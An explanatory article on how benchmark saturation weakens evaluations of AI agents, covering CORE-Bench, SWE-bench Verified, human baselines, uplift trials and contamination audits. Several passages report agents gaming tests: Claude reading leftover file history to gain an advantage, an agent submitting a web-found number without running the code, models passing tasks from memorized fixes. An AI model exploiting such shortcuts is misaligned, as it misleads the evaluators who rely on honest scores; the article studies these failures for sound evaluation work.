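# How benchmark saturation undermines evaluations of AI agents, and how agents are compared with human experts instead

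## Agents, benchmarks and what it means to reach the top of one

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. For example, an agent can open a spreadsheet, change it and save it, rather than just answer a question about it as a chatbot does. Developers compare agents mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. The best agents now reach the top of many benchmarks within months of a benchmark's release, and some evaluators have turned to giving agents and human experts the same work and comparing the results.

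A model alone only produces text. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes, feeds back the results and stores notes on earlier steps. Testing an agent therefore means testing a model and a scaffold together, as the AI developer Anthropic explains in its guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The scaffold can affect the score considerably. For the February 2026 system card (the test report that accompanies a new model) of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also ran a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, on 89 command-line tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 57.5% of them in a generic scaffold and 64.7% in OpenAI's own. Evaluators use the term elicitation for the effort they put into prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out a model's best performance.

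### From an instruction to a score

In an invented task, the instruction is to find every customer whom a firm billed twice in March and save their account numbers in a file named duplicates.txt. The benchmark's software starts a clean virtual computer, called the environment, which contains a folder of invoices. The agent lists the folder, opens two invoices to check their layout and writes a short script that looks for repeats. The script crashes because half the invoices put the month before the day. The agent corrects the script, runs it again, gets seven account numbers, saves them and reports that it has finished.

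A grader, in this case a small program that the agent cannot see, then compares the saved file with the correct list and ignores the agent's closing report. Anthropic makes the same distinction with a flight booking. An agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Here, the agent passes only if the file contains all seven correct numbers and no wrong ones.

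Models do not act the same way every time, so evaluators run each task several times from a clean start. The pass rate is the average over all attempts and all tasks. It is a poor measure of consistency, since an agent that passes 75% of its attempts will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time.

Graders have faults too. If the instruction had left out the file's name, an agent could have saved a perfect list under another name and failed. An audit of Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark mentioned above, found a fault of this kind. Faulty tasks lower a benchmark's ceiling, the highest score it allows in practice, to below 100%.

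### How a near-perfect score can mislead

Suppose that the best agents pass about 97 of a hundred such tasks. There are three separate reasons to be careful with that number.

The test may no longer separate the agents. If one agent passes 97 of 100 tasks and another passes 95, the two-point gap is smaller than the variation expected from chance, which is typically about three points. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score near the ceiling and can't be told apart statistically. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of saturation and finds that it is high or very high for 29 of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks.

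In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) traces the general-knowledge exam MMLU through the whole cycle of saturation. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023. Since 2024, every leading model has scored between 88% and 93%. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores have almost no room to rise further, and companies have stopped reporting them.

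Agent benchmarks have the same problem. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) re-scored published runs from eight of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, the score gaps between neighbours in the top ten are smaller than the errors in the tests that grade them. Hu attributes much of this to pass/fail grading, which discards information. In a re-run of Terminal-Bench, models that tied on passes differed more than tenfold on the underlying quantity that the pass/fail grade was based on. This suggests that grading on that quantity would be an easier fix than writing harder tasks. It would help only where one passing answer can be better than another, which rules out tasks such as listing seven account numbers, where the answer is either right or wrong.

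A high score may also come from something other than the intended skill. If the benchmark's builders left the correct list in a neighbouring folder, an agent could pass by copying it, without doing any bookkeeping. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) breaks such failures into three steps: the set-up exposes a shortcut, the agent exploits it, and readers credit the score to the ability the benchmark was built to measure. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an advantage in internal tests by reading the file history left over from earlier attempts. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, has a similar effect even when the agent does nothing wrong during the test.

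Opportunities to cheat are common. The auditing tool in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) found at least one major flaw in each of ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores without attempting to solve any tasks. An audit like this proves that cheating is possible, but someone has to read the record of a particular agent's runs to determine whether it cheated.

Finally, an agent can earn its score without cheating on a test that omits much of the job. Someone in a real accounts office would have to decide whether a corrected invoice counts as billing twice, ask a colleague why March looks odd, and work out what to tell the customers. Lee points out that benchmark tasks are mostly well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while tasks at work connect to other tasks and people, and their goals shift. The degree to which a score measures the ability it is said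 to measure is called construct validity.

Even people who build benchmarks disagree about how much this gap matters. On a 2026 podcast from the research group Epoch AI, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, argued that a benchmark supports claims only about tasks like its own, and that readers have expected too much. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski was less comfortable with the gap. Adamczewski would have predicted in 2020 that an AI able to answer half the questions on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems that a web search cannot solve, would change the economy far more than such models did. Adamczewski suspects that long, messy work may not fit into a benchmark at all. The two positions still overlap, since both leave open how similar a new task must be to those in a benchmark before the score carries over.

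Fixing one of these three problems doesn't fix the others. Harder invoices would spread the scores out again, but the answers could still be in the next folder. Locking the answers away wouldn't make the task more like office work, and a realistic task can saturate as fast as an artificial one. Akhtar and colleagues provide some evidence that the problems are independent. Keeping test data private is a standard guard against contamination, yet they found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. Only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison is weak.

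### How fast benchmarks are filling up

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), concludes that evaluations meant to stay hard for years are now "saturated in months". The table gives the report's figures for five agent benchmarks. The last column shows the human baseline, which is people's measured performance on the same tasks, where the report states one.

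| Benchmark | What the agent does | Earlier score | Latest score in the report | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 hacking puzzles of professional difficulty | 15% (2024) | 93% | not stated |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Technical jobs at a command line | 20% (February 2025) | 77.3% | not stated |
| GAIA | Questions that need web browsing and file handling | 20% (January 2025) | 74.5% (September 2025) | 92% |
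| WebArena | 812 tasks on realistic websites | 15% (2023) | 74.3% | 78.2% |
| OSWorld | 369 tasks in desktop and web programs | 12% | 66.3% | about 72% |

Most of these figures describe early 2026 at the latest, and at least one was out of date almost at once. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% on OSWorld in February 2026, level with the computer science students who supplied the human baseline. The report's figure of "close to 100%" for SWE-bench Verified in 2025 is also easy to misread, because it is a share of the human baseline. The raw score of the best models was about 80%.

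A full score is also good news. If a test is valid and agents have stopped failing it, they can do the task it measures, so Akhtar and colleagues treat saturation as neutral in itself. Engineering teams keep such tests and run them on every new version of an agent, because a drop below 100% means something has broken. Burnham goes further, arguing that even a benchmark that agents max out on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a measurement.

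### Failed tests as safety evidence

Saturation matters mainly because developers use benchmarks to argue that a model is safe to release, as well as to rank it on leaderboards. They test whether the model could help somebody build a biological weapon, break into a network or automate AI research, and they compare the results with thresholds and human baselines. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) catalogues thresholds and baselines of this kind. The usual argument is a "rule-out", in which the developer tests the model on a task that is easier than the dangerous activity. If the model fails, it presumably cannot carry out the dangerous activity either.

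The argument works only if the model fails after testers have seriously tried to elicit the dangerous ability. If the model passes, it may or may not have that ability, and the developer can no longer use the test as evidence that the model lacks it.

Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4.6. The model had saturated all of the company's tests of hacking ability, and Anthropic wrote that it could no longer use them to track progress. Anthropic also used benchmarks to check whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Low enough scores would have ruled this out on their own, but the model roughly reached the cutoffs, and an experimental scaffold more than doubled its result on one of these tests. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not replace such a researcher, but it relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

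METR, a Berkeley non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, examined that reasoning as an outside reviewer. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes the survey. On the key question, the lowest probability employees could choose was below 50%, which covers everything from impossible to nearly even odds. Five of the 16 employees first gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic then followed up with those five. METR agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of its own measurements and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of automated research. It judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate on its own.

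The problem also arose with an earlier model, OpenAI's o3. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, o3 did well on one biology test that OpenAI itself called nearly saturated, and matched or beat the expert baseline on three more. OpenAI judged its models to be "on the cusp" of the danger threshold but did not explain which results would have changed its mind.

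### Comparing agents with people

One response is to write harder tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports several such efforts in computer security, including one from the testing lab Irregular. The other is to compare agents with people, which evaluators do in three ways that are easy to confuse. The billing task shows how they differ.

For a human baseline, the evaluators give the same hundred billing tasks to a group of bookkeepers. Suppose the bookkeepers pass 88%. The evaluators can now compare the agent's 97% with a human score, but any leaks or omissions in the tasks remain. Human baselines are also often missing or inconsistently measured, and they get more expensive as tasks grow longer. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, one programmer's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

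In a head-to-head comparison, the agent and a bookkeeper each receive a real firm's ledgers and write a report on whatever is wrong with them. A senior accountant then judges both reports by the same standard, preferably without knowing who wrote which. The result is usually a win rate, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the agent's work, with some rule for counting ties. The task can be open-ended, with no single correct answer or fixed list of things to find, so it doesn't need a maximum score that everyone could reach. Burnham's favourite precedent is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where Google submitted its model's proofs anonymously and the judges graded them by the same process as the students' proofs.

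Uplift measures how much people's work improves when they have AI help. To measure it, the evaluators would give the agent to a random half of the bookkeepers and compare the two groups' reports. An agent that wins most head-to-head comparisons could still produce little uplift, for instance if its users spend the time they save on checking its work. Better test scores do not guarantee more uplift either. Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed its predecessor, Opus 4.5, across a suite of biology tasks, but in Anthropic's uplift trial with experts, the newer model helped them slightly less and their work contained slightly more critical errors.

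## CORE-Bench: measuring when a test can no longer separate agents

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and get the same results. At its release in September 2024, the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. Its builders declared it solved less than fifteen months later but kept studying it afterward, which makes it a good case for examining how useful a saturated test still is.

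### Rerunning published papers

People often fail to reproduce papers too. In a 2022 challenge, volunteers fully reproduced only 18 of the 28 machine-learning papers they tried, although all 28 came with code. Software libraries change after a paper appears, and authors often don't record which versions they used.

Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built *CORE-Bench* by turning 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science into tasks at three levels of difficulty, and reserved 45 papers for testing. At the Hard level, the agent gets the paper's code, its data and a short file of instructions. It has to install the right libraries, find the script that produces a given result, run it and answer questions about the output. One question asks for a neural network's accuracy after the tenth round of training, and others require reading a value off a chart. The agent passes only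 if it answers every question about the paper correctly.

CORE-Bench's builders took all of its papers from CodeOcean, a website that stores research code together with a working software environment, and kept only those whose code ran in under 45 minutes and gave stable results. To set the answer key, they ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should land 95% of the time.

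*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticizes this selection as biased towards papers that are already reproducible. Siegel and colleagues saw no need for irreproducible papers because they wanted to measure whether agents can run code. But someone checking a new paper doesn't know in advance whether its code works, and a CORE-Bench score is no evidence that an agent would notice if the code didn't work.

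Scores stayed moderate until late 2025. In CORE-Agent, the benchmark builders' scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% and the newer Opus 4.5 only 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, and it scored 78%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team's December 2025 announcement, reports that a manual check of the remaining failures found eight tasks where the grader had rejected correct answers and a ninth that needed a dataset no longer on the web. With those corrections, the score was 95%.

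In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) searched the agents' logs for faulty tasks, repaired or removed those they found, and added ten new tasks. They then tested 20 combinations of model, scaffold and settings on the resulting 39 tasks, called CORE-Bench v1.1. Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent scored 100%. The runners-up tied at 97.4%, or 38 of the 39 tasks.

### Why scores near the top carry little information

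Test designers often use a logistic model, in which each agent has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the difference between the two sets the probability p of a pass:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Under this model, the information that one task provides about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent passes the task. If the agent passes half of the time, this product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it passes 98% of the time, the product is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, which is about 13 times smaller. An evaluator would need about 500 tasks with a 98% pass rate to measure ability as precisely as with 39 tasks with a 50% pass rate.

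The same gain in ability raises an agent's score less when the score is already near 100%. Suppose a new agent has twice its predecessor's odds of passing each of 39 tasks. If the predecessor passed 50% of the time, the new agent passes 67% of the time and gains six or seven passes. If the predecessor passed 98% of the time, the new agent passes 99% of the time and gains only 0.4 of a pass on average, so an evaluator would usually see no change.

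This also means that tasks that are too easy or too hard for the agents are mostly a waste of money. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites earlier work in which evaluators spent less and got much the same rankings of agents by keeping only the tasks of medium difficulty.

The logistic model simplifies by assuming that all tasks draw on one ability. CORE-Bench doesn't quite fit this assumption, because agents with identical scores sometimes fail on different papers.

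### The saturation index, step by step

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the gap between the best and the fifth-best score with the gap that chance could produce. For CORE-Bench v1.1, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Take the best score and the fifth-best. They are 1 and 38/39 (0.9744), so the gap is 0.0256.
2. Choose an effective number of tasks. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the actual number, so 39 tasks count as 6.24.
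3. For each score s, divide s(1 − s) by the effective number of tasks. This gives 0 for the perfect score and 0.0040 for the other. Add the two and take the square root to get the standard error of the gap, 0.063.
4. Divide the gap by its standard error, which gives 0.41.
5. Square the result and take e to the power of minus that number. The index is e^−0.164, or about 0.85.

The index runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means the gap is small compared with chance. Akhtar and colleagues call values of at least 0.7 high and values of at least 0.9 very high, so CORE-Bench v1.1 is highly saturated.

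If all 39 tasks count in step 2, the standard error falls to 0.025 and the index to about 0.36, which is only moderate, even though the agents' scores haven't changed. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. If they used the actual number of questions, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and would almost never count as saturated. Some reduction is reasonable, since similar tasks and grading errors make a test less precise than its size suggests, but the square root isn't derived from either.

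Akhtar and colleagues tested how much the choice affects results across their whole sample. When they used the full number of tasks, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for declaring a particular one saturated.

The index also depends on which five scores are used. Most of the runs that tied at 97.4% used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with different settings, so the tie is unsurprising. If only each model's best run counts, Opus 4.5 is fifth, with 35 of 39 tasks solved. The table shows the index for both ways of choosing scores, and for CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"), a second set of 19 tasks from mostly different disciplines. The values are calculated from the scores that Nadgir and colleagues report.

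| Scores compared | Index with the square root of the number of tasks | Index with the full number |
|---|---|---|
| v1.1, five best runs (39/39 and 38/39) | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| v1.1, best run of each of five models (39/39 and 35/39) | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| OOD, five best runs (19/19 and 17/19) | 0.60 | 0.11 |

Another weakness is that step 3 treats a perfect score as having no uncertainty. Nadgir and colleagues give 39 out of 39 a 95% confidence interval of 91% to 100%. Allowing for that uncertainty would raise every value in the table.

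A simpler way to compare two agents is to count the papers on which their grades differ. The leader's grades differ from each runner-up's on one of the 39 papers they all worked on. One disagreement can't establish which agent is better, whatever the effective number of tasks.

### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text-only benchmarks, most of them from major AI developers' reports or widely cited papers. They found high or very high saturation in 29, including 14 where it was very high. Calculating the index with the full number of tasks instead of its square root always gives a lower value, so this stricter convention would reduce the count of 29.

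The index can also be high when models haven't mastered the task. The formula contains no fixed ceiling, so five models that cluster at 20% can produce as high an index as five that cluster at 99%. Akhtar and colleagues use the term "stagnation" for clustering below the ceiling, which a new kind of model may end.

Saturation is more common among older benchmarks, affecting 55% of those more than five years old and 43% of those released in the past two years. That trend isn't statistically significant by itself, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the properties together. The researchers suggest that developers gradually adapt their models to any fixed test. Test size has an effect partly because the formula gives a larger test a lower index for the same scores.

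Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Crowdsourced benchmarks were the most saturated, but they were also older on average, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to expert authorship. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were not visibly less saturated than multiple-choice ones, and neither were benchmarks with private test data compared with public ones. Keeping test data private can keep the answers out of training data, but developers can still learn what kind of question to expect.

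### What the logs showed

Nadgir and colleagues argue that a test can still be useful for other measurements after accuracy on it saturates. They examined the tasks first. A tool called Docent used language models to flag suspicious steps in the agents' logs, and the researchers checked the flagged cases and all the failures by hand.

Of the 45 original Hard tasks, 15 contained errors and 20 allowed shortcuts. Four had both problems, so 31 tasks, or more than two-thirds of the test, needed removal or repair. One question asked for the highest value on a chart's axis, but the answer key gave the lowest. Seven tasks had grading errors, such as rejecting a correct number because the agent hadn't rounded it. Shortcuts let agents answer correctly without doing the task. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, and an agent could guess it because the plotting software assigns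 colours in a standard order.

Most of these faults didn't show up when agents were weak, because an agent that can't install the libraries never gets far enough to run into a bad answer key or exploit a shortcut. The December check had found errors in only nine tasks, but it concentrated on answers the grader had marked wrong, and shortcuts turn up among those marked right.

Removing the shortcuts lowered the top scores only slightly, so shortcuts can't be the main reason that agents did well. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code dropped from 95% after manual correction to 90% on v1.1, but a difference that small on about 40 tasks could easily be due to chance.

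CORE-Bench OOD tests whether the skill measured by CORE-Bench carries over to other fields. Ten of its 19 tasks come from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. Twelve agents, all using OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold, scored between 84% and 100%. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that saturation extends to these fields. The high scores are more convincing than the differences between agents, because with 19 tasks even a ten-point gap could be due to chance. The researchers also removed five tasks after examining failures by these same agents. It is right to remove faulty tasks, but looking for them among the failures tends to raise scores.

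### Scaffolds, cost and reliability

The largest differences on v1.1 came from scaffolds. GPT-5.4 at its medium setting passed 94.9% of the tasks in Codex CLI and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. But Opus 4.6 got its perfect score in CORE-Agent, so neither scaffold is better for every model. CORE-Agent allowed five hours per task and the other scaffolds 45 minutes, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the extra time should have helped GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent.

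On one of the papers, GPT-5.4 running in CORE-Agent found an empty input folder because the links to the data were broken. It searched the web for the paper's published result instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex CLI, the same model ran the code, traced a crash to a file path that was too long, changed one setting and got the right answer. Across the logs that Nadgir and colleagues studied, agents succeeded 95% of the time when they made a targeted fix to the original code and 68% of the time when they rewrote it from scratch.

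A single leaderboard score is weak evidence about the model alone, because changing the scaffold can reverse the order of two models. On the original Hard tasks, Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5 by nine points in CORE-Agent but lost to it by 36 in Claude Code. Even within one scaffold, Codex CLI, GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in one release than in a later one.

Agents with equal scores also differed in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high setting both reached 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost roughly 60% less. Costs varied before saturation too. On the public *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Opus 4.1 scored 51% in a run that cost $412, while Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 78% for $87.

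To measure reliability, Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times each and asked them after every task how confident they were. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent. On average, the agents passed 93% of the tasks but reported 32% confidence, and no agent's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than guessing. This matters to scientists who would use an agent's confidence to decide which results to check. Saturation weakens this evidence, however, because a 93% pass rate leaves only about 14 failures per agent.

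### Measuring uplift instead of holding a contest

A highly accurate agent may not save its users time, because they can lose hours to its remaining failures. Nadgir and colleagues therefore ran a small randomized trial of uplift. Five people with master's degrees in data science tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, ten in machine learning and ten in social science. Two or three people worked independently on each paper, which made 50 sessions in all.

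Each person did five papers with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI and five with ordinary web search but no generative AI. A random procedure decided which. Every session had a limit of three hours. To separate the effect of the agent from differences between papers and people, the researchers fitted this model:

log(duration) = constant + effect of working manually + effect of the paper + effect of the person + error

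The estimated effect of working manually was 0.7485, which means manual sessions lasted e^0.7485, or 2.11, times as long as assisted ones. The study's standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8 for this ratio. The true ratio may be higher, because five of the 25 manual sessions reached the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did.

In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did all the work after a person started it, so most of the trial came close to comparing an agent's speed with a person's. The agent also left only two of its 114 obstacles unresolved, while people working alone left 11 of 60.

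The trial has serious limits. All five participants co-authored the study and knew when they were using the agent, so their expectations could have affected how fast they worked. The machine-learning papers had all won awards, and their code may be unusually well documented. The researchers had no verified answers apart from the published results, so they measured speed but not correctness. Scientists also learn how an analysis works by going through its code by hand, and the researchers did not measure that benefit.

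Larger trials have found smaller effects or none. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. In a follow-up that began that August, the ten programmers who returned took 18% less time with AI and 47 new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

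METR considers its follow-up unreliable because programmers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. These are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the trial probably understates its benefit. Nadgir and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the papers, but their participants had a stake in the study.

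Asking people how much AI helps them is cheaper but even less reliable. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how much people had misjudged their speed in the earlier trial.

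### Replace the test, keep it or change the scoring

The usual response to saturation is to retire a test and build a harder one. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) supports this, provided that the new tests also differ in kind. Classic benchmarks used short, text-only tasks that were easy to grade and that experts did better than AI. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of those features. For example, evaluators could set math problems that no human has solved but whose solutions a computer can check. They could also submit AI work to law reviews or writing contests, where people already judge one another's work.

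Nadgir and colleagues object that harder successors mostly continue the competition over accuracy. That may suit developers competing with one another, but someone choosing an agent also needs to know its cost, its consistency and how much it depends on its scaffold. Replacing benchmarks often also makes progress difficult to follow. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu examined the reports for 57 flagship models and found that only a third of the agent results in a report were comparable with those for the same company's previous flagship. Repairing an old test causes a milder form of this problem, since scores on v1.1 are not directly comparable with those on the original.

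The evidence from CORE-Bench supports keeping a repaired test for some purposes. Only capable agents could expose its faults, and the repaired version is a cheap way to compare costs or catch scaffold updates that break something. But the evidence that it can tell the best agents apart is weaker than Nadgir and colleagues claim. In their study of failures, 46 of the 56 came from CORE-Agent and OpenCode, the two scaffolds with lower average scores. Most of what they learned about how agents fail therefore came from agents that had not saturated the test, as the p(1 − p) rule would predict. Evaluators need other tasks to find out what the best agents still can't do.

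Governments may find it harder than researchers do to replace saturated benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation often can't be updated as fast as the benchmarks become outdated. In the worst case, a saturated test with known faults creates false confidence that a question about AI's abilities has been settled.

In November 2026, Dong and colleagues proposed keeping the tasks and changing the scoring. The clearest evidence comes from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants compete to find the best solution to an optimization problem. Under the contests' own scoring, the ten best models fall into three statistically distinct groups. Dong and colleagues re-scored the same runs as pass or fail, using the median human contestant's score as the threshold. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and all ten fell into a single group,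 although nearly half of all the runs had beaten the median human.

Giving partial credit below the human level didn't help, because scores were still capped at that level. Raising the bar to the contest winner's level split the best recent models into two groups, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 then scored zero on every contest, so the test could no longer separate those weaker models.

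The score that Dong and colleagues propose instead gives credit beyond the human reference:

score = log(result / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

Suppose an expert makes a slow program four times as fast and an agent makes it 16 times as fast. With the original speed as the baseline, the expert scores 1 and the agent scores log 16 / log 4 = 2. Both would get the same mark on a pass/fail test. Scores can't fall below 0 or rise above 3, so that no single task dominates the average. On ALE-Bench, this method restored the three groups.

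Graded scoring doesn't work everywhere. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail scoring still separated the best models, and graded scoring made them harder to tell apart. Many tests also lack a suitable quantity to grade. Dong and colleagues found such a quantity in only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and in none of the tasks sampled from three other agent benchmarks. CORE-Bench has the same limitation, because a reproduced result either matches the original or it doesn't. One agent may reproduce a result more cheaply than another, but Dong and colleagues advise reporting cost separately, since a combined score on ALE-Bench mostly ranked the models by cost.

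## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: checking whether high scores are earned

Repairing CORE-Bench's faults lowered its top scores only slightly. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks that became the standard test of coding agents after 2024, is more troubling. Based on OpenAI's count of the faulty tasks, its best scores are now higher than agents should be able to reach through sound work alone.

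### How a GitHub issue becomes a task

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together. A user reports a bug or asks for a feature in a post called an issue. A programmer then submits a change to the code, called a pull request, usually with new tests. The project's maintainers review the change and merge it into the code.

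For each task, the agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood just before the human fix was merged, and has to edit the files. It doesn't see the human fix, known as the gold patch, or the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two groups of tests that decide the grade. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the human fix, so a failure there means the agent has broken something else. The agent has to pass every test in both groups and gets no partial credit.

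This method saves a lot of work, because programmers have already written the issue, the fix and the tests. But they wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a discussion that the agent can't read. In one issue, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn pointed out that a function ignored one of its settings. The maintainers decided to retire the setting, and the hidden test requires the exact wording of their warning, which an agent would find nearly impossible to produce from the issue alone.

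OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. It had 93 developers examine 1,699 tasks from the original test, with three developers on each, and discarded a task if any of the three found a serious problem. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI drew the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original test to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose within each level of difficulty, which suggests that the screening did remove unfair tasks.

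The remaining tasks are mostly small. The developers estimated that an engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and less than an hour for another 52% (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Epoch AI). Nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. Even a fully earned score therefore shows mainly how well an agent makes short repairs to well-known Python projects.

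### Tests that fail correct work

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. The reviewers found material faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

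About 49 of the tasks had what OpenAI calls narrow tests, which require details of the solution that the issue doesn't mention. One of these tasks comes from pylint, a Python code checker that includes a program for drawing diagrams of how software is organized. The issue is a request for the diagrams to include type hints, which are programmers' notes about the kind of data a variable holds. The human fix put part of this work in a new function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. If an agent writes code that draws the diagrams correctly but gives the function another name, the tests crash before checking any diagrams.

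About 26 more tasks had wide tests, which check for behaviour that the issue doesn't specify. In one example from sympy, an algebra library, a pull request fixed three separate issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the task description includes only one of them, that the function misses the root zero. The tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

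These counts give a rough ceiling. If correct solutions can't pass the 82 faulty tasks and the other 418 are fair, the highest score an agent can earn is 418/500, or about 84%. The top score of 80.9% would be less than three points, or about 14 tasks, below that ceiling.

The ceiling isn't strict, because OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and an agent may sometimes guess an unstated name from the style of the surrounding code. Estimates of the share of faulty tasks also differ. OpenAI's audit implies 16%, but Brand and Denain put it at 5% to 10% in 2025. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, judged 14 invalid and extrapolated from that sample. Their estimate assumes that tasks solved by most of the agents are sound. OpenAI's evidence on contamination weakens that assumption, because a model that has memorized the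 answer can pass an unfair task.

### What the models remembered

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added the parameter in about version 4.1, and decided to implement it.

Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. If an agent scored 80.9% and 31 of its passes came from faulty tasks, it would have passed about 374 of the 418 sound tasks, or 89%. It could still improve on the sound tasks, even though its overall score suggests that almost no room is left.

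OpenAI then checked for contamination more systematically in three models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The procedure was as follows:

1. For each task, another model, GPT-5, received the description, the gold patch and the tests.
2. GPT-5 questioned the model under examination for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details of the task. It could change its approach after each answer and even supply the first words of the reply.
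3. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each answer contained.
4. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in its questions.

OpenAI's staff also reviewed the strong cases it published. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced details of the task description and the fix, including the new pattern for valid usernames. Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix in an astronomy library had changed, and quoted a code comment word for word.

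GPT-5.2 wrote out the fix for a Django issue after seeing part of one sentence from the issue. This example is less clear-cut because that part included the detail that the software shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. A good programmer could guess half of the fix from that, but the other half, which covers a missing password, is harder to guess.

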